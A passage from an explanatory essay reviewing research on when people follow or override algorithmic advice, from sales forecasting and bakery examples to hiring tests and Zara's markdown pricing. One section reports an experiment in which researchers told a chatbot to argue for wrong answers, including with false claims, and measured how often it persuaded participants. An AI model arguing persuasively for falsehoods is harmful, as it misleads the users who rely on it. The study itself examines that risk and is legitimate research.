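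- The opaque version showed past sales and the forecast.
- The transparent version also split each forecast into a general level and the effects of the season, the weekday and any special event.
- The editable version showed the same components and let people redraw them.

The model's forecast is the sum of its components. For Memorial Day 2016, it started from a level of 72, subtracted 28.4 for the time of year and 16.5 for a Monday, and added 43.1 for the holiday, which gives about 70. People could change the final forecasts in all three versions.

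After exclusions, about 75 people used each version. The table gives the share of forecasts they changed, and the size of their changes as a share of the total change needed to make the forecasts perfect. Relative error is the final forecast's error divided by the model's, so a value above 1 means people made the forecast worse. Satisfaction combines four ratings, including perceived understanding.

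| Version | Forecasts changed | Size of changes | Relative error | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 86% | 0.38 | 1.07 | 5.13 |
| Transparent | 78% | 0.25 | 1.05 | 4.74 |
| Editable | 62% | 0.32 | 1.08 | 4.31 |

People who saw the components changed the forecasts less, so by this measure they relied more on the model. But they were no more satisfied, and users of the editable version were significantly less satisfied than users of the opaque one. A company choosing a version by satisfaction questionnaire would have picked the opaque one, whose users changed the forecasts most. Relative error did not differ significantly, so the extra reliance brought no detectable gain in accuracy.

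People who had received no explanation of the model rated their understanding of it highest, and those who could edit its components rated theirs significantly lower (p = 0.004). This looks like the illusion of explanatory depth again. Someone who tries to redraw a yearly sales pattern finds out that they don't know what it should look like, much as someone who tries to explain a sewing machine finds out that they don't know how it works. An explanation that teaches people something can therefore lower their ratings of their own understanding.

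Explanations can also lower trust. The paper cites 2022 research by Lehmann and colleagues indicating that people may distrust an algorithm if transparency makes it look too simple.

Two weaknesses in the experiment may have made transparency seem to increase reliance more than it did. First, participants chose among separate job listings on Mechanical Turk, and the opaque version paid best per hour because it took less time. More experienced workers may have picked it, noticed that the bonus rewarded improvements without penalising mistakes, and so changed more forecasts. Second, participants who had spent longer learning the editable software may have felt that they had already done their job, and so changed fewer forecasts.

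### Explanations in conversation

Schott, Hienert and Kern (2026), in *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?*, watched seven people use a chatbot that recommends laptops. Participants could press a button to see an explanation of the ranking, with a chart of how well each laptop matched the request and a table of the penalties that had lowered its position. Four participants found the explanation hard to interpret, which was the most serious of the seven usability problems the researchers identified. One participant asked why a laptop had a price penalty of 34%, and couldn't see why the ranking penalised storage when they had never asked for any.

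Participants still rated the chatbot highly, and six of the seven would use or try such an adviser. Four wanted more control or more tailored answers. One asked for filters like those on a shopping site, another wanted to sort the results, and the other two mainly wanted explanations or ratings better suited to their needs. Seven people are enough to find problems but not to estimate how common they are, and nobody used a version without the explanation.

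Still, the storage penalty suggests how explaining a model could make people want more control. A user who sees that the system has added a requirement will want to remove it. Likewise, the planner could see that the model has subtracted 16 trays because it's Monday, even though the shop next door is closing and its customers will come to hers. Before she saw the components, she might have assumed that the forecast already accounted for the closure.

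People who understand an adviser's reasons can also disagree with them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, examined whether people choose AI advisers for their reasons or their conclusions. First, 121 participants filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work, and chose which of three advisers they would want to ask. Someone who valued caring for others above achievement would see replies like these, shown with the share of all choices that each type of adviser received:

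- Go to the party, because being there shows that you care (31%).
- Go to the party, because it will strengthen your reputation (29%).
- Stay at home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself (40%).

Park and colleagues conclude that people favour an adviser that argues from their values but recommends the opposite decision. A simpler explanation is that participants ignored the reasons and chose the adviser whose recommendation they wanted. If they wanted the "opposite" decision in 40% of cases, the only adviser recommending it would be chosen 40% of the time and the other two would split the remaining 60% about equally, which is almost exactly what happened.

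The explanation is plausible because the researchers inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire rather than asking them what they would do. When two advisers recommended the same decision for different reasons, participants chose them about equally often (p = 0.54), so the experiment provides little evidence that reasons mattered. The researchers had also written a fourth kind of reply, which recommended the opposite decision for reasons the person valued less. Including it would have shown whether people preferred the "opposite" adviser for its reasons.

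Participants then considered using the same advisers for new tasks, without seeing any recommendations. The "opposite" adviser lost its lead, and no adviser was reliably ahead. Park and colleagues suggest that people care more about an adviser's decisions when it takes on a task for them. But the simpler explanation also fits, because participants no longer had a specific recommendation to agree with.

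The clearest result is that participants were less willing to give an adviser control than to consult one. For each of six hypothetical tasks, including replying to an apology and screening job candidates, they could pick an adviser to consult and an adviser to act on their behalf, or decline. They declined 12% of the time when the adviser would only be consulted and 38% of the time when it would act. The tasks and what participants knew about how the advisers reasoned were the same in both cases.

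## Can people tell which advice to override?

People who can override advice have to decide when to do so. This is easiest to analyse when there are only two options. Suppose the bakery's software recommends each evening whether to keep a batch of cream cakes for the next day or throw it away, and the planner can do the opposite.

### When does an override help?

Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases. A planner overrides 20 of the 100 recommendations, 8 of which are wrong. Each override makes a wrong decision right or a right decision wrong, so she corrects 8 decisions and spoils 12. Accuracy falls from 80% to 80 + 8 − 12 = 76%.

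In general, if she overrides k recommendations and w of them were wrong, the number of right decisions changes by

w − (k − w) = 2w − k

Overriding produces a net gain only if more than half of the overridden recommendations were wrong. With 20 overrides, 10 wrong recommendations would break even and 11 would produce a small gain.

This test is demanding. If she had picked 20 recommendations to override at random, about 4 would have been wrong. Of the 20 she chose, 8 were wrong, so she has some ability to tell good advice from bad. She still made the results worse, because she also overrode 12 recommendations that were right.

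The test also gets harder as the algorithm improves. The planner overrode 40% of the wrong recommendations (8 of 20) and 15% of the right ones (12 of 80). If she kept to those rates with other models, the results per 100 decisions would be:

| Right recommendations | Errors she corrects | Right decisions she spoils | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16 | 9 | 67% |
| 80 | 8 | 12 | 76% |
| 95 | 2 | 14 | 83% |

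If a model is right 80% of the time, an employee must override its wrong advice at four times the rate at which she overrides its right advice to correct as many errors as she introduces. If the model is right 95% of the time, the ratio rises to 19. So when a company replaces a mediocre model with a good one, its employees' overrides may start to do more harm than good, even though the employees judge as well as they did before.

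All this assumes that both kinds of mistake cost the same. If they don't, let F be the cost of following wrong advice and R the cost of overriding right advice. Overrides pay on average if the share of them that hit wrong advice is above

R / (F + R)

If the two costs are equal, the threshold for overriding is one half. Suppose instead that selling a spoiled batch costs the bakery £900 and throwing away a good one costs £100. When the model recommends keeping the cakes, the threshold is 100/1,000, or 10%. When it recommends throwing them away, the threshold is 900/1,000, or 90%.

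If all 20 recommendations the planner overrode were to keep the cakes, she saved 8 × £900 and wasted 12 × £100, a net gain of £6,000. She was right to override that often, even though accuracy fell from 80% to 76%.

With more than two options, the planner may reject wrong advice and still choose another wrong option. Suppose she finds the right option in a share q of the cases where she rejects wrong advice, and all errors are equally bad. Her overrides then break even if a share 1/(1 + q) of them reject wrong advice. For q = 0.5, that share is two thirds.

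People have more margin for error when they adjust numerical forecasts. An adjustment helps if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the model's error. If the model forecasts 80 trays and the shop would sell 70, any order between 60 and 80 is an improvement. The range of helpful adjustments is therefore widest when the forecast is far off.

### People with AI compared with AI alone

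*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Results were also worse for making decisions than for creating something, such as a text.

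When the AI is more accurate than the person using it, the two together can do worse than the AI alone only if the person overrides right answers with wrong ones. Accepting wrong advice can't cause this loss, because the AI alone would have made the same mistake.

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* gives examples from medical diagnosis, baggage screening and face matching. It suggests that people want to contribute something, underestimate how accurate the systems are and trust human judgment more. In one study it cites, experienced radiologists looking for lung cancer in scans were right about 60% of the time, and an AI system 80%. If a radiologist using the AI reached 70%, a hospital that had relied on the radiologist alone would be pleased, but the AI alone would have been more accurate.

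The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled appeared between 2020 and 2023, so most of them tested systems that are now outdated. Knowing which advice to override is still a problem with better systems, because people then have to override more selectively.

### Adjusting the wrong forecasts

In principle, people could adjust only the forecasts that look furthest off. Sele and Chugunova (2024) examined whether they do in *Putting a human in the loop*. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, did the maths test task that Dietvorst and colleagues used in 2018.

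Participants made 20 predictions in four blocks. Before each block, they chose whether to receive recommendations from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers told them both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and selected recommendations that differed by at most 2 percentiles between the two. Of the participants, 108 had to submit the recommendations unchanged, and 184 could adjust them freely.

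Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they couldn't adjust its recommendations and 73% of the time when they could (p = 0.01). The p-value is about what one would get by treating all 1,168 choices as independent, but each participant made four, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than it looks. Participants who could adjust the recommendations were also more confident in their predictions (48 out of 100, compared with 41 for those who couldn't).

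The adjustments people made left the predictions less accurate. People were less likely to adjust recommendations with large errors than those with small errors, and when they did adjust the ones with large errors, they tended to change them less.

A likely explanation is that participants saw the same nine facts about each student that the model used. The model makes its largest errors on students whose scores don't fit their profiles, such as a student whose profile shows every advantage but who scores badly. Someone who reads that profile will also expect a high score, so the recommendation looks reasonable. Participants also received no feedback during the experiment, so they couldn't learn where the model tended to be wrong.

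People also stayed closer to the algorithm's recommendations than to the nearly identical human ones. This could have been because people who liked the algorithm chose it, so 40% of the time the researchers gave participants in the adjustable condition the source they hadn't chosen.

In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, a post on Oxford Law Blogs, Sele and Chugunova conclude that the participants failed to act as an emergency brake. They add that the result may depend on the system's reliability, the person's expertise and whether the person can examine the system's inputs.

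### Seeing how the model works

People might spot more errors if they knew how a model makes its predictions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression model.

All participants who were given a model saw the same predictions for the same apartments, and only the presentation of the model differed. Some people saw a model that used two features of an apartment (floor area and number of bathrooms), and others saw one that used eight. Some saw the weight the model gave to each feature, and others saw the model as a black box.

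In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each of 12 apartments, which tested how well they actually understood it. They then saw the model's prediction and estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments were unusual because they had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were far too high.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at guessing its predictions. But on the ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than other participants did, even though it was more accurate than they were. On the unusual apartments, they corrected the model's mistakes less than people given a black-box model did. So an explanation can improve people's actual understanding of a model and still make them worse at overriding it.

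Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra information had distracted people from the apartments themselves. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. In the third experiment, participants estimated each price before they saw the model. Those who then saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than participants in the first two experiments had, perhaps because they had already noticed the unusual number of bathrooms.

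For the planner, a warning that next Saturday is unlike any in the sales data might therefore be more useful than a list of the model's weights, but it would only help with errors that someone can anticipate. The result on error correction comes from two visibly strange apartments, both of which the model priced too high. The students in Zurich faced a harder problem, since nothing in the profiles marked the cases where the model failed.

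Explanations of individual recommendations also do not reliably help people tell which ones to override. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge reviews and answer law school admission questions with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not improve accuracy further. They made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

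An explanation that works this way reduces good and bad overrides alike, so it raises accuracy only if the overrides were lowering accuracy overall. This would explain a pattern that *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) mentions, in which explanations had improved performance only where the AI alone did better than both the person alone and the two together. Under those conditions, anything that makes people accept the AI's advice more often will look like better judgment.

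Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people accept wrong advice partly because checking it takes effort. In five experiments, 731 participants worked with a simulated AI to find the way out of a maze. How often they accepted its wrong answers depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money was at stake. An explanation can therefore reduce over-reliance if it makes checking the answer much easier than solving the problem.

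Their argument can be written as a rule. Checking a recommendation is worthwhile if

chance it is wrong × chance the check reveals it × cost of the error > cost of checking

Suppose an error costs the bakery £40 and a check reveals half of all errors. Checking is then worth £4 if the model is right 80% of the time, but only £1 if it is right 95% of the time. If a check takes £2 worth of a planner's time, she should check the first model but not the second. Checking is worth less as models become more accurate, so some automation bias may be a sensible way to save time.

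Companies can also make people slow down before they follow advice. Buçinca and colleagues ran experiments, described by He and colleagues, in which people had to decide before they saw the advice, wait for it or ask for it. These measures reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but they make every decision take longer.

### Overrated competence

Checking the advice isn't enough if people misjudge their own ability. A study by He and colleagues tested whether people who overrate their performance rely too little on AI. The 249 participants answered logic questions with four options each, saw an AI system's advice and could then change their answers. In each set of six questions, the researchers made the advice right four times and wrong twice. After each set, participants estimated how many they had answered correctly.

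Participants got 57% of their final answers right and would have got 67% right by always following the advice. Their final answer differed from the advice about a third of the time. If they found the right answer in half the cases where they rejected wrong advice, then about 47% of their overrides were of wrong advice. That share would have had to be 67% for them to do as well as they would have by always following the advice.

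He and colleagues divided participants by how they had judged their performance on the first set:

| | Underrated themselves | Accurate | Overrated themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the advice after disagreeing with it | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Corrected a wrong answer when the advice was right | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Kept a right answer when the advice was wrong | 67% | 41% | 27% |

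People who overrated themselves followed the advice less often, as the researchers had predicted. They were no better at resisting wrong advice, so stubbornness alone doesn't explain their behavior.

Part of the difference is built into the comparison, because the same six questions determined both people's accuracy and their group. Suppose everyone is equally able and expects to get four questions right. Those who are unlucky and get two right will count as overrating themselves, so their group will automatically have low accuracy. Since the advice was usually right, people who ignored it also tended to score lower, which made them more likely to end up in that group. Their low reliance on the advice may have caused at least some of the apparent overconfidence.

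The same problem affects the test of a remedy. Between the two sets, about half of the participants worked through four questions with feedback, including explanations of their mistakes. Among those who had misjudged themselves, the average misjudgment fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. In the second set, accuracy rose from 46% to 51% among people who had overrated themselves, but this rise was not statistically significant. Accuracy fell from 73% to 55% among people who had underrated themselves.

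He and colleagues suggest that the feedback made the people who had underrated themselves feel superior to the AI. If so, they should have followed its advice less, but they agreed with it about as often as before (68% of the time in the first set and 70% in the second). Chance is a simpler explanation. People selected for an unusually good or bad result will usually score closer to the average the next time, even without feedback. Measuring the effect of the feedback would require comparing these people with others who had misjudged themselves by as much but received none.

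Some participants also saw which parts of the text had most influenced the AI's answer. In the first set, this had no detectable effect on how much they relied on the advice or how many questions they got right.

### Telling people how good the algorithm is

Another way to help people decide when to override an algorithm is to tell them how good it is. In the third study of his dissertation, Ertel compared two kinds of information about sales forecasts. One was the forecasting tool's "technical effectiveness", meaning how well it picks up the patterns in past sales. The other was predictability, meaning how far past sales contain such patterns.

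A tool can be excellent in the first respect and still produce poor forecasts. If a shop's sales vary randomly, no method will forecast them well, and the software can only avoid making the forecasts worse.

Ertel and his co-workers recruited 400 people online and kept 338 who passed all the checks. Participants played a sales planner and rated the credibility of four forecasts from 1 to 7. The sales figures came from a real manufacturer. One experiment used products with highly predictable sales and the other used products with barely predictable ones. Some participants read that the tool's effectiveness was high, some read whether predictability was high or low, some read both and some read neither. All of these statements were true. The average ratings were:

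| Information shown | Predictable sales | Unpredictable sales | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.74 | 4.22 | 0.52 |
| Effectiveness | 5.35 | 4.84 | 0.51 |
| Predictability | 5.36 | 3.11 | 2.25 |
| Both | 5.52 | 3.74 | 1.78 |

Reading that the tool was effective raised credibility by about 0.6 points in both experiments, but it didn't make people any better at telling good forecasts from bad ones. Reading about predictability increased the difference in credibility between good and bad forecasts from about half a point to more than two points. These differences come from separate experiments, but both recruited people in the same way.

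To overcome algorithm aversion, researchers often recommend telling people about an algorithm's abilities. If Ertel is right, this will also make people accept forecasts they should doubt.

Ertel treats the higher ratings for unpredictable sales as unwarranted, which is a little harsh. Someone who knows nothing about a tool has reason to rate its forecasts higher after learning that it works properly, even for a product whose sales are hard to predict. There is also no correct rating on a scale from 1 to 7. The stronger evidence for Ertel's view is that ratings rose equally for both kinds of product, when they should have risen less for the unpredictable ones.

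The study measured ratings, not overrides. A question on whether the company should adopt the tool was unusable because both ends of the answer scale had the same label by mistake. Doubting a forecast also doesn't necessarily justify overriding it. If a shop's sales are close to random, the planner's own guess will probably be no better than the model's. If she knows that sales are hard to predict, she should expect errors and perhaps keep some spare rolls, but she still can't tell which way to change the forecast.

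### Assistants that are always wrong

The advice in these experiments was usually reasonable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested advice that was sometimes deliberately wrong. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

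In the first experiment, 123 participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the chatbot that had been right in all four earlier ones persuaded 95% of them, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. In the second experiment, 128 participants received no feedback, and the figures were 90% and 89%, although the instructions warned participants that the chatbot might not be correct.

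The fifth question in those experiments was one that participants were unsure about, so they had little reason to resist. The third experiment was a harder test for the chatbot. The last question was the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers also randomly decided who received feedback. The table shows how many people gave up their right answer:

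| | Chatbot had always been right | Chatbot had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

People who received feedback mostly learned to ignore the bad chatbot. But they also learned to trust the good one, and two thirds of them then accepted its wrong answer to a question where they had been almost certain of the right one. An algorithm with an excellent record poses the same problem, because its record is a good reason to accept its advice but also leads people to accept its rare errors.

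The hints only told participants which answer was supposedly correct, so they are closer than the conversations to a sales forecast or a risk score. Far fewer people followed the hints. A chatbot can also defend a wrong answer when someone questions it. This difference from numerical advice may explain why people in earlier experiments, who received numerical advice from humans, could sometimes recognise a poor adviser without feedback. A fluent argument for the wrong answer to a physics question may be less obviously wrong than a forecast of 800 trays for a small shop.

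In the fourth experiment, some participants received advice from another person instead of the chatbot. Across all conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the chatbot 83% of the time and with the human adviser 65% of the time. A good record made only the chatbot more persuasive. In the last conversation, it persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

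When Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the chatbot's record couldn't have affected whether its answer was true, they found that true answers persuaded people more often than false ones, but mainly when people had been confident. The difference was about 17 percentage points at 90% confidence and about 1 point at 50%. This result is exploratory, but it makes sense that people can recognise bad advice on subjects they know and are least able to do so when they most need advice.

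The experiments used GPT-5 and GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, and newer models may argue better. The questions were also deliberately misleading, so participants got only about half of them right on their own. Most assistants make occasional, accidental errors, and people would find these even harder to learn from than four errors in a row.

The planner at least gets sales figures every evening, but they don't always show whether she was right to override the model. If the model forecasts 80 trays but she sends 60 and they sell out, she learns only that demand was at least 60. The order looks like a success because nothing went to waste, and she may never find out whether customers would have bought the other 20.

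## What happens when managers override algorithms in business?

The planner's company can judge whether she was right to override the model by comparing the model's forecast and her final figure with actual sales over thousands of orders. One day's sales may not be enough. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues made this comparison in supply-chain companies in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009). The figures below come from an earlier version, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), and may differ slightly from the published ones.

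### Adjusting sales forecasts

The researchers collected about 66,000 forecasts from a retailer and three manufacturers, which made drugs, food and household products. Software first computed a forecast for each product from past sales. People from forecasting, marketing, production and sales then met to agree on a final figure, using what they knew about promotions, customers, stock and the weather. The manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their monthly forecasts. The retailer changed 14% of its weekly forecasts in one product group and 8% in another.

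The table covers only the forecasts that people changed. It gives the errors as a percentage of actual sales, and the averages exclude extreme values.

| Forecasts | Average error, software | Average error, final | Median error, software | Median error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
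| Retailer, raised | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

When people lowered forecasts, both the median and the average error fell. When the retailer's staff raised forecasts, the errors doubled. When the manufacturers raised them, the median error fell a little, but some very bad increases pulled the average up.

The averages probably make raising forecasts look worse than it was, because errors are measured as a percentage of sales. If a shop sells 40 trays and the forecast was 80, the error is 100%. If it sells 80 and the forecast was 40, the error is only 50%. A forecast that is too low can't be off by more than 100%, but one that is too high can be.

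Lowered forecasts may also look more accurate than they were, because sales figures don't include what customers would have bought if a product hadn't sold out. This matters less for companies that keep plenty of spare stock.

Neither problem excuses the increases that went in the wrong direction. After the manufacturers raised a forecast, sales turned out lower than the software had predicted 34% of the time. At the retailer this happened 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. When manufacturers had adjusted a forecast in the wrong direction, their next adjustment was also in the wrong direction 33% of the time, so they were not simply expecting the right change a month too early.

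To separate useful knowledge from noise, Fildes and colleagues looked at the size of the changes. They assumed that people make large changes when they consider their information reliable and small ones when they are unsure. Large changes were more often in the right direction. When manufacturers raised forecasts, 74% of changes above the median size were in the right direction, compared with 55% of those below it. For the retailer, the figures were 61% and 36%.

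But the more people changed a forecast, the more the final figure tended to exceed sales. A company could therefore tell its planners to skip small changes and check large increases more carefully. Skipping the small changes would mostly save time, since they do little damage.

Managers have reasons to make small changes to forecasts even when they have no new information. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, a review of this research, notes that an adjustment can show that a manager has checked the forecast and make her look competent, particularly if nobody tracks whether it helped. For example, a planner who approves all forty forecasts unchanged may worry that her manager will question whether she is needed.

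Incentives can also explain why people raise forecasts too much. The marketing team that planned a promotion wants it to succeed, and a sales team may want more stock than it needs. In an older survey that Fildes and colleagues cite, 92% of forecasters at a multinational thought that office politics influenced their forecasts. Raising a forecast to avoid running out of stock is a poor solution because the systems that order new stock are designed for unbiased forecasts.

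The quality of the software matters too. At the retailer, repeating the previous week's sales would have been more accurate than either the software's forecast or the adjusted one. When staff lowered forecasts, they cut the average error from 40.9% to 28.5%, but using the previous week's sales would have cut it to 24.5%. Staff were partly making up for a poor model, and a company could fix that problem more cheaply by replacing the model.

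These forecasts date from 2003 to 2005, and better models leave less for people to correct. But *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* describes a 2021 case study of a British pharmaceutical company in which the pattern still appeared. Large reductions improved the forecasts, while increases, especially small ones, made them less accurate on average.

### Information that the model lacks

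The best reason to override a model is private information, meaning relevant facts that the person knows but that are missing from the model. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in 1954. A model may predict very well who will go to the cinema, but anyone who learns that a person has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction for that person. The planner's knowledge of the roadworks outside her shop is the same kind of information.

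Private information justifies an override only if the model lacks it. If the planner adds 20 trays for a holiday that the model already includes, she counts the holiday twice.

Managers seem to know things that models miss. In a 1990 study of five companies, Blattberg and Hoch found that managers' forecasts explained on average 25% of the variance that the models left unexplained. Combining the two kinds of forecast improved accuracy. But managers with useful knowledge can still make bad overrides, because they can apply it to the wrong cases or give it too much weight.

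Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, tested whether the benefits of overriding outweigh the mistakes. They worked with a retailer of car spare parts whose merchants could override a data-driven tool's stocking decisions. An experiment is particularly useful here because a shop can't observe the profit it would have made from a part it didn't stock. When someone changes a sales forecast, by contrast, the software's original number can still be compared with sales.

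On average, the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%, but the effect depended on how long a product had been on the market. Kesavan and Kushwaha found that the merchants did better than the tool for products whose sales were still growing, but worse for mature and declining products.

Merchants' private information would explain this difference. A part for a new car has a short sales history, and past sales are a poor guide when demand is rising. A merchant who talks to garages may learn about the increase before it appears in the data. For an old part, the sales record probably reflects most of what the merchant knows, so an override is more likely to add noise.

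The retailer could therefore allow overrides for growing products and block them for the rest. It should first test this rule on new decisions, because the difference between product groups in one experiment could be partly due to chance. Banning all overrides based on the average result would also have stopped the ones that made money.

### Overruling a hiring test

The effect of an override is even harder to measure in hiring, because the company never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) got around this by comparing managers who often overruled a test with those who seldom did.

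The 15 companies in the study hired people for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. The companies paid for several weeks of training, but half of the new workers whose full employment the researchers could observe left within 99 days. An online test rated 48% of applicants green (high potential), 32% yellow and 20% red. The companies encouraged managers to use the ratings but let them hire anyone they wanted.

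The test itself was useful, since workers hired after its introduction stayed about 25% longer. Different locations introduced it at different times, so the researchers could compare people hired with and without it while allowing for differences between locations and dates.

Hoffman and colleagues measured how often managers made exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant when a green one was available. They divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible with the same applicants and vacancies. Suppose a manager has three green and two yellow applicants for two jobs, and hires one of each. The manager has passed over two greens for a yellow, which counts as two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have passed over three greens twice, for a maximum of six exceptions. The manager's exception rate is 2/6, or 33%. Across 445 managers and about 91,000 hires, the average rate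 was 22%.

Managers might make exceptions because they know something about an applicant, or because of mistakes and personal preferences. The researchers describe a manager's aims with a simple formula:

U = (1 − k)a + kb

Here, *a* is how good the applicant would be for the company, and *b* is anything else that attracts the manager, such as a shared hobby or a confident manner that the manager mistakes for ability. The weight *k* runs from 0, when the manager cares only about *a*, to 1, when the manager cares only about *b*.

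Managers make more exceptions when they have better information about a, but also when k is higher, and these two causes have opposite effects on the quality of the people they hire. If all managers had a k of 0, those who made more exceptions would be the best informed, and their workers should stay longer. But workers hired by managers who made more exceptions left sooner, even when the researchers compared managers at the same location and accounted for applicants' test scores. So at least some exceptions came from bias or mistakes.

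The researchers found no evidence that exceptions went with higher output per hour, which they had figures on for roughly a quarter of the workers. The data therefore don't support the explanation that managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for more productive workers.

A bigger weakness is that the data include hires but not job offers. A manager who hires a yellow applicant after the green ones turn her down appears to have overruled the test, even though she followed it. Comparing managers within a location removes the effect of an unattractive workplace, but not that of an unpleasant manager, who may put off good applicants and cause new workers to quit early.

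Some of the exceptions may still have been good decisions, since a manager can be right about some applicants and biased about others. Hoffman and colleagues mention limiting the number of exceptions as a possible compromise between full discretion and none. A limit would make managers save their exceptions for the cases they are most confident about, but this would work only if managers are more often right when they are more confident.

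### Habit and workload

Managers may also override an algorithm because they keep making decisions the way they did before it was introduced. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied this at the Spanish fashion chain Zara, where one manager in each country sets end-of-season clearance prices with help from a small committee. In a 2008 trial, a system that recommended markdowns raised revenue by almost 6%. But when Zara introduced it more widely in 2010, managers often ignored its recommendations.

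Before they had the system, the managers looked mainly at how soon the stock would run out, and they merged price categories to have fewer prices to set. Data from seven clearance campaigns indicate that they kept these habits after it was introduced. In countries where Zara owned the shops, each additional week needed to clear the stock was associated with a 2.3% increase in the probability that a manager would depart from the recommended price and a 10.8% increase in the size of the departure.

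At Zara, one can tell habit from local knowledge by looking at when managers override the system. A manager who had heard about a rival's sale would have a reason to cut prices that the system might not take into account. But slow-moving stock isn't private information, because a system for setting clearance prices presumably accounts for how much is left to sell. If managers depart from the advice whenever stock moves slowly, they are probably giving stock too much weight.

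Workload affected managers differently. In countries with Zara's own shops, each additional price a manager had to set was associated with a 6.8% increase in the probability of departing from the advice. Franchise managers showed a weak tendency in the other direction and seem to have left more of the work to the system. Being busy can therefore make people follow an algorithm or fall back on a familiar rule, depending on which feels easier. For a busy planner, that may depend on whether the order form already contains the model's number.

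Zara tried to weaken the old habit by changing what managers saw on the screen. It first displayed the revenue measure that the system maximised, but this had no significant effect on how often managers followed the advice. It then added a reference point that made the measure easier to interpret. With both changes, franchise managers followed the recommendations 9.5 percentage points more often, up from 46.4%. The managers of Zara's own shops, who had already begun to consider the measure, followed them only slightly more often, according to UCLA Anderson Review, the business school's magazine.

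Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca report that the two changes also helped increase revenue, so at least some of the earlier overrides had cost money. Even after the changes, franchise managers rejected the advice in more than 40% of cases.

Zara had deliberately kept the decision with its managers. Companies may do this partly because automatic pricing can go badly wrong. Algorithms that copied competitors' prices once priced a textbook at $23 million. A manager could easily have justified an override there, but such errors are much rarer than disagreements over whether to mark an item down by 30% or 40%.

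Habit can also stop people from using a power their company gives them. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* describes an experiment in which a pharmacy chain let local managers set prices. The managers took two months to start doing so, and then tended to raise the prices of expensive drugs. The experiment was about the freedom to set prices rather than algorithmic advice, but a company that measures overrides in the first few weeks after a change may still learn little about what its managers will do later.

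### Starting from workers' own forecasts

Letting people contribute before an algorithm gives its advice could satisfy their wish for a say without making the result worse. *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* (Kawaguchi, 2019; published in *Management Science* in 2021) tested this with a company that runs drinks vending machines in the Tokyo area.

The company has to decide which drinks to put in each machine. To find out how well a new drink sells, it has to stock it, and because space is limited, each trial takes the place of another drink. Kawaguchi's algorithm recommended a selection for every machine each week, then used the sales to update its estimates for the following week. In simulations, it increased revenue.

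In the field, the algorithm's advice did not have its intended effect because workers, on average, did not follow it, even though they had an incentive to increase sales, according to a research summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023). The main reason they gave for ignoring the advice was the extra work, according to an earlier summary (HKUST, 2022). High-performing workers were more likely to ignore it.

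Kawaguchi then asked workers to predict the sales of new products and used their predictions as the algorithm's starting values, a form of process control. The workers became somewhat more willing to follow the advice, and here high performers responded more than others.

A starting value does limited harm even if it is wrong. Suppose a worker predicts that a machine will sell 40 cans of a new iced tea a week, when the true average is 20. An algorithm could treat the prediction as if it were two weeks of sales data:

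estimate = (2 × prediction + total sales so far) / (2 + number of weeks)

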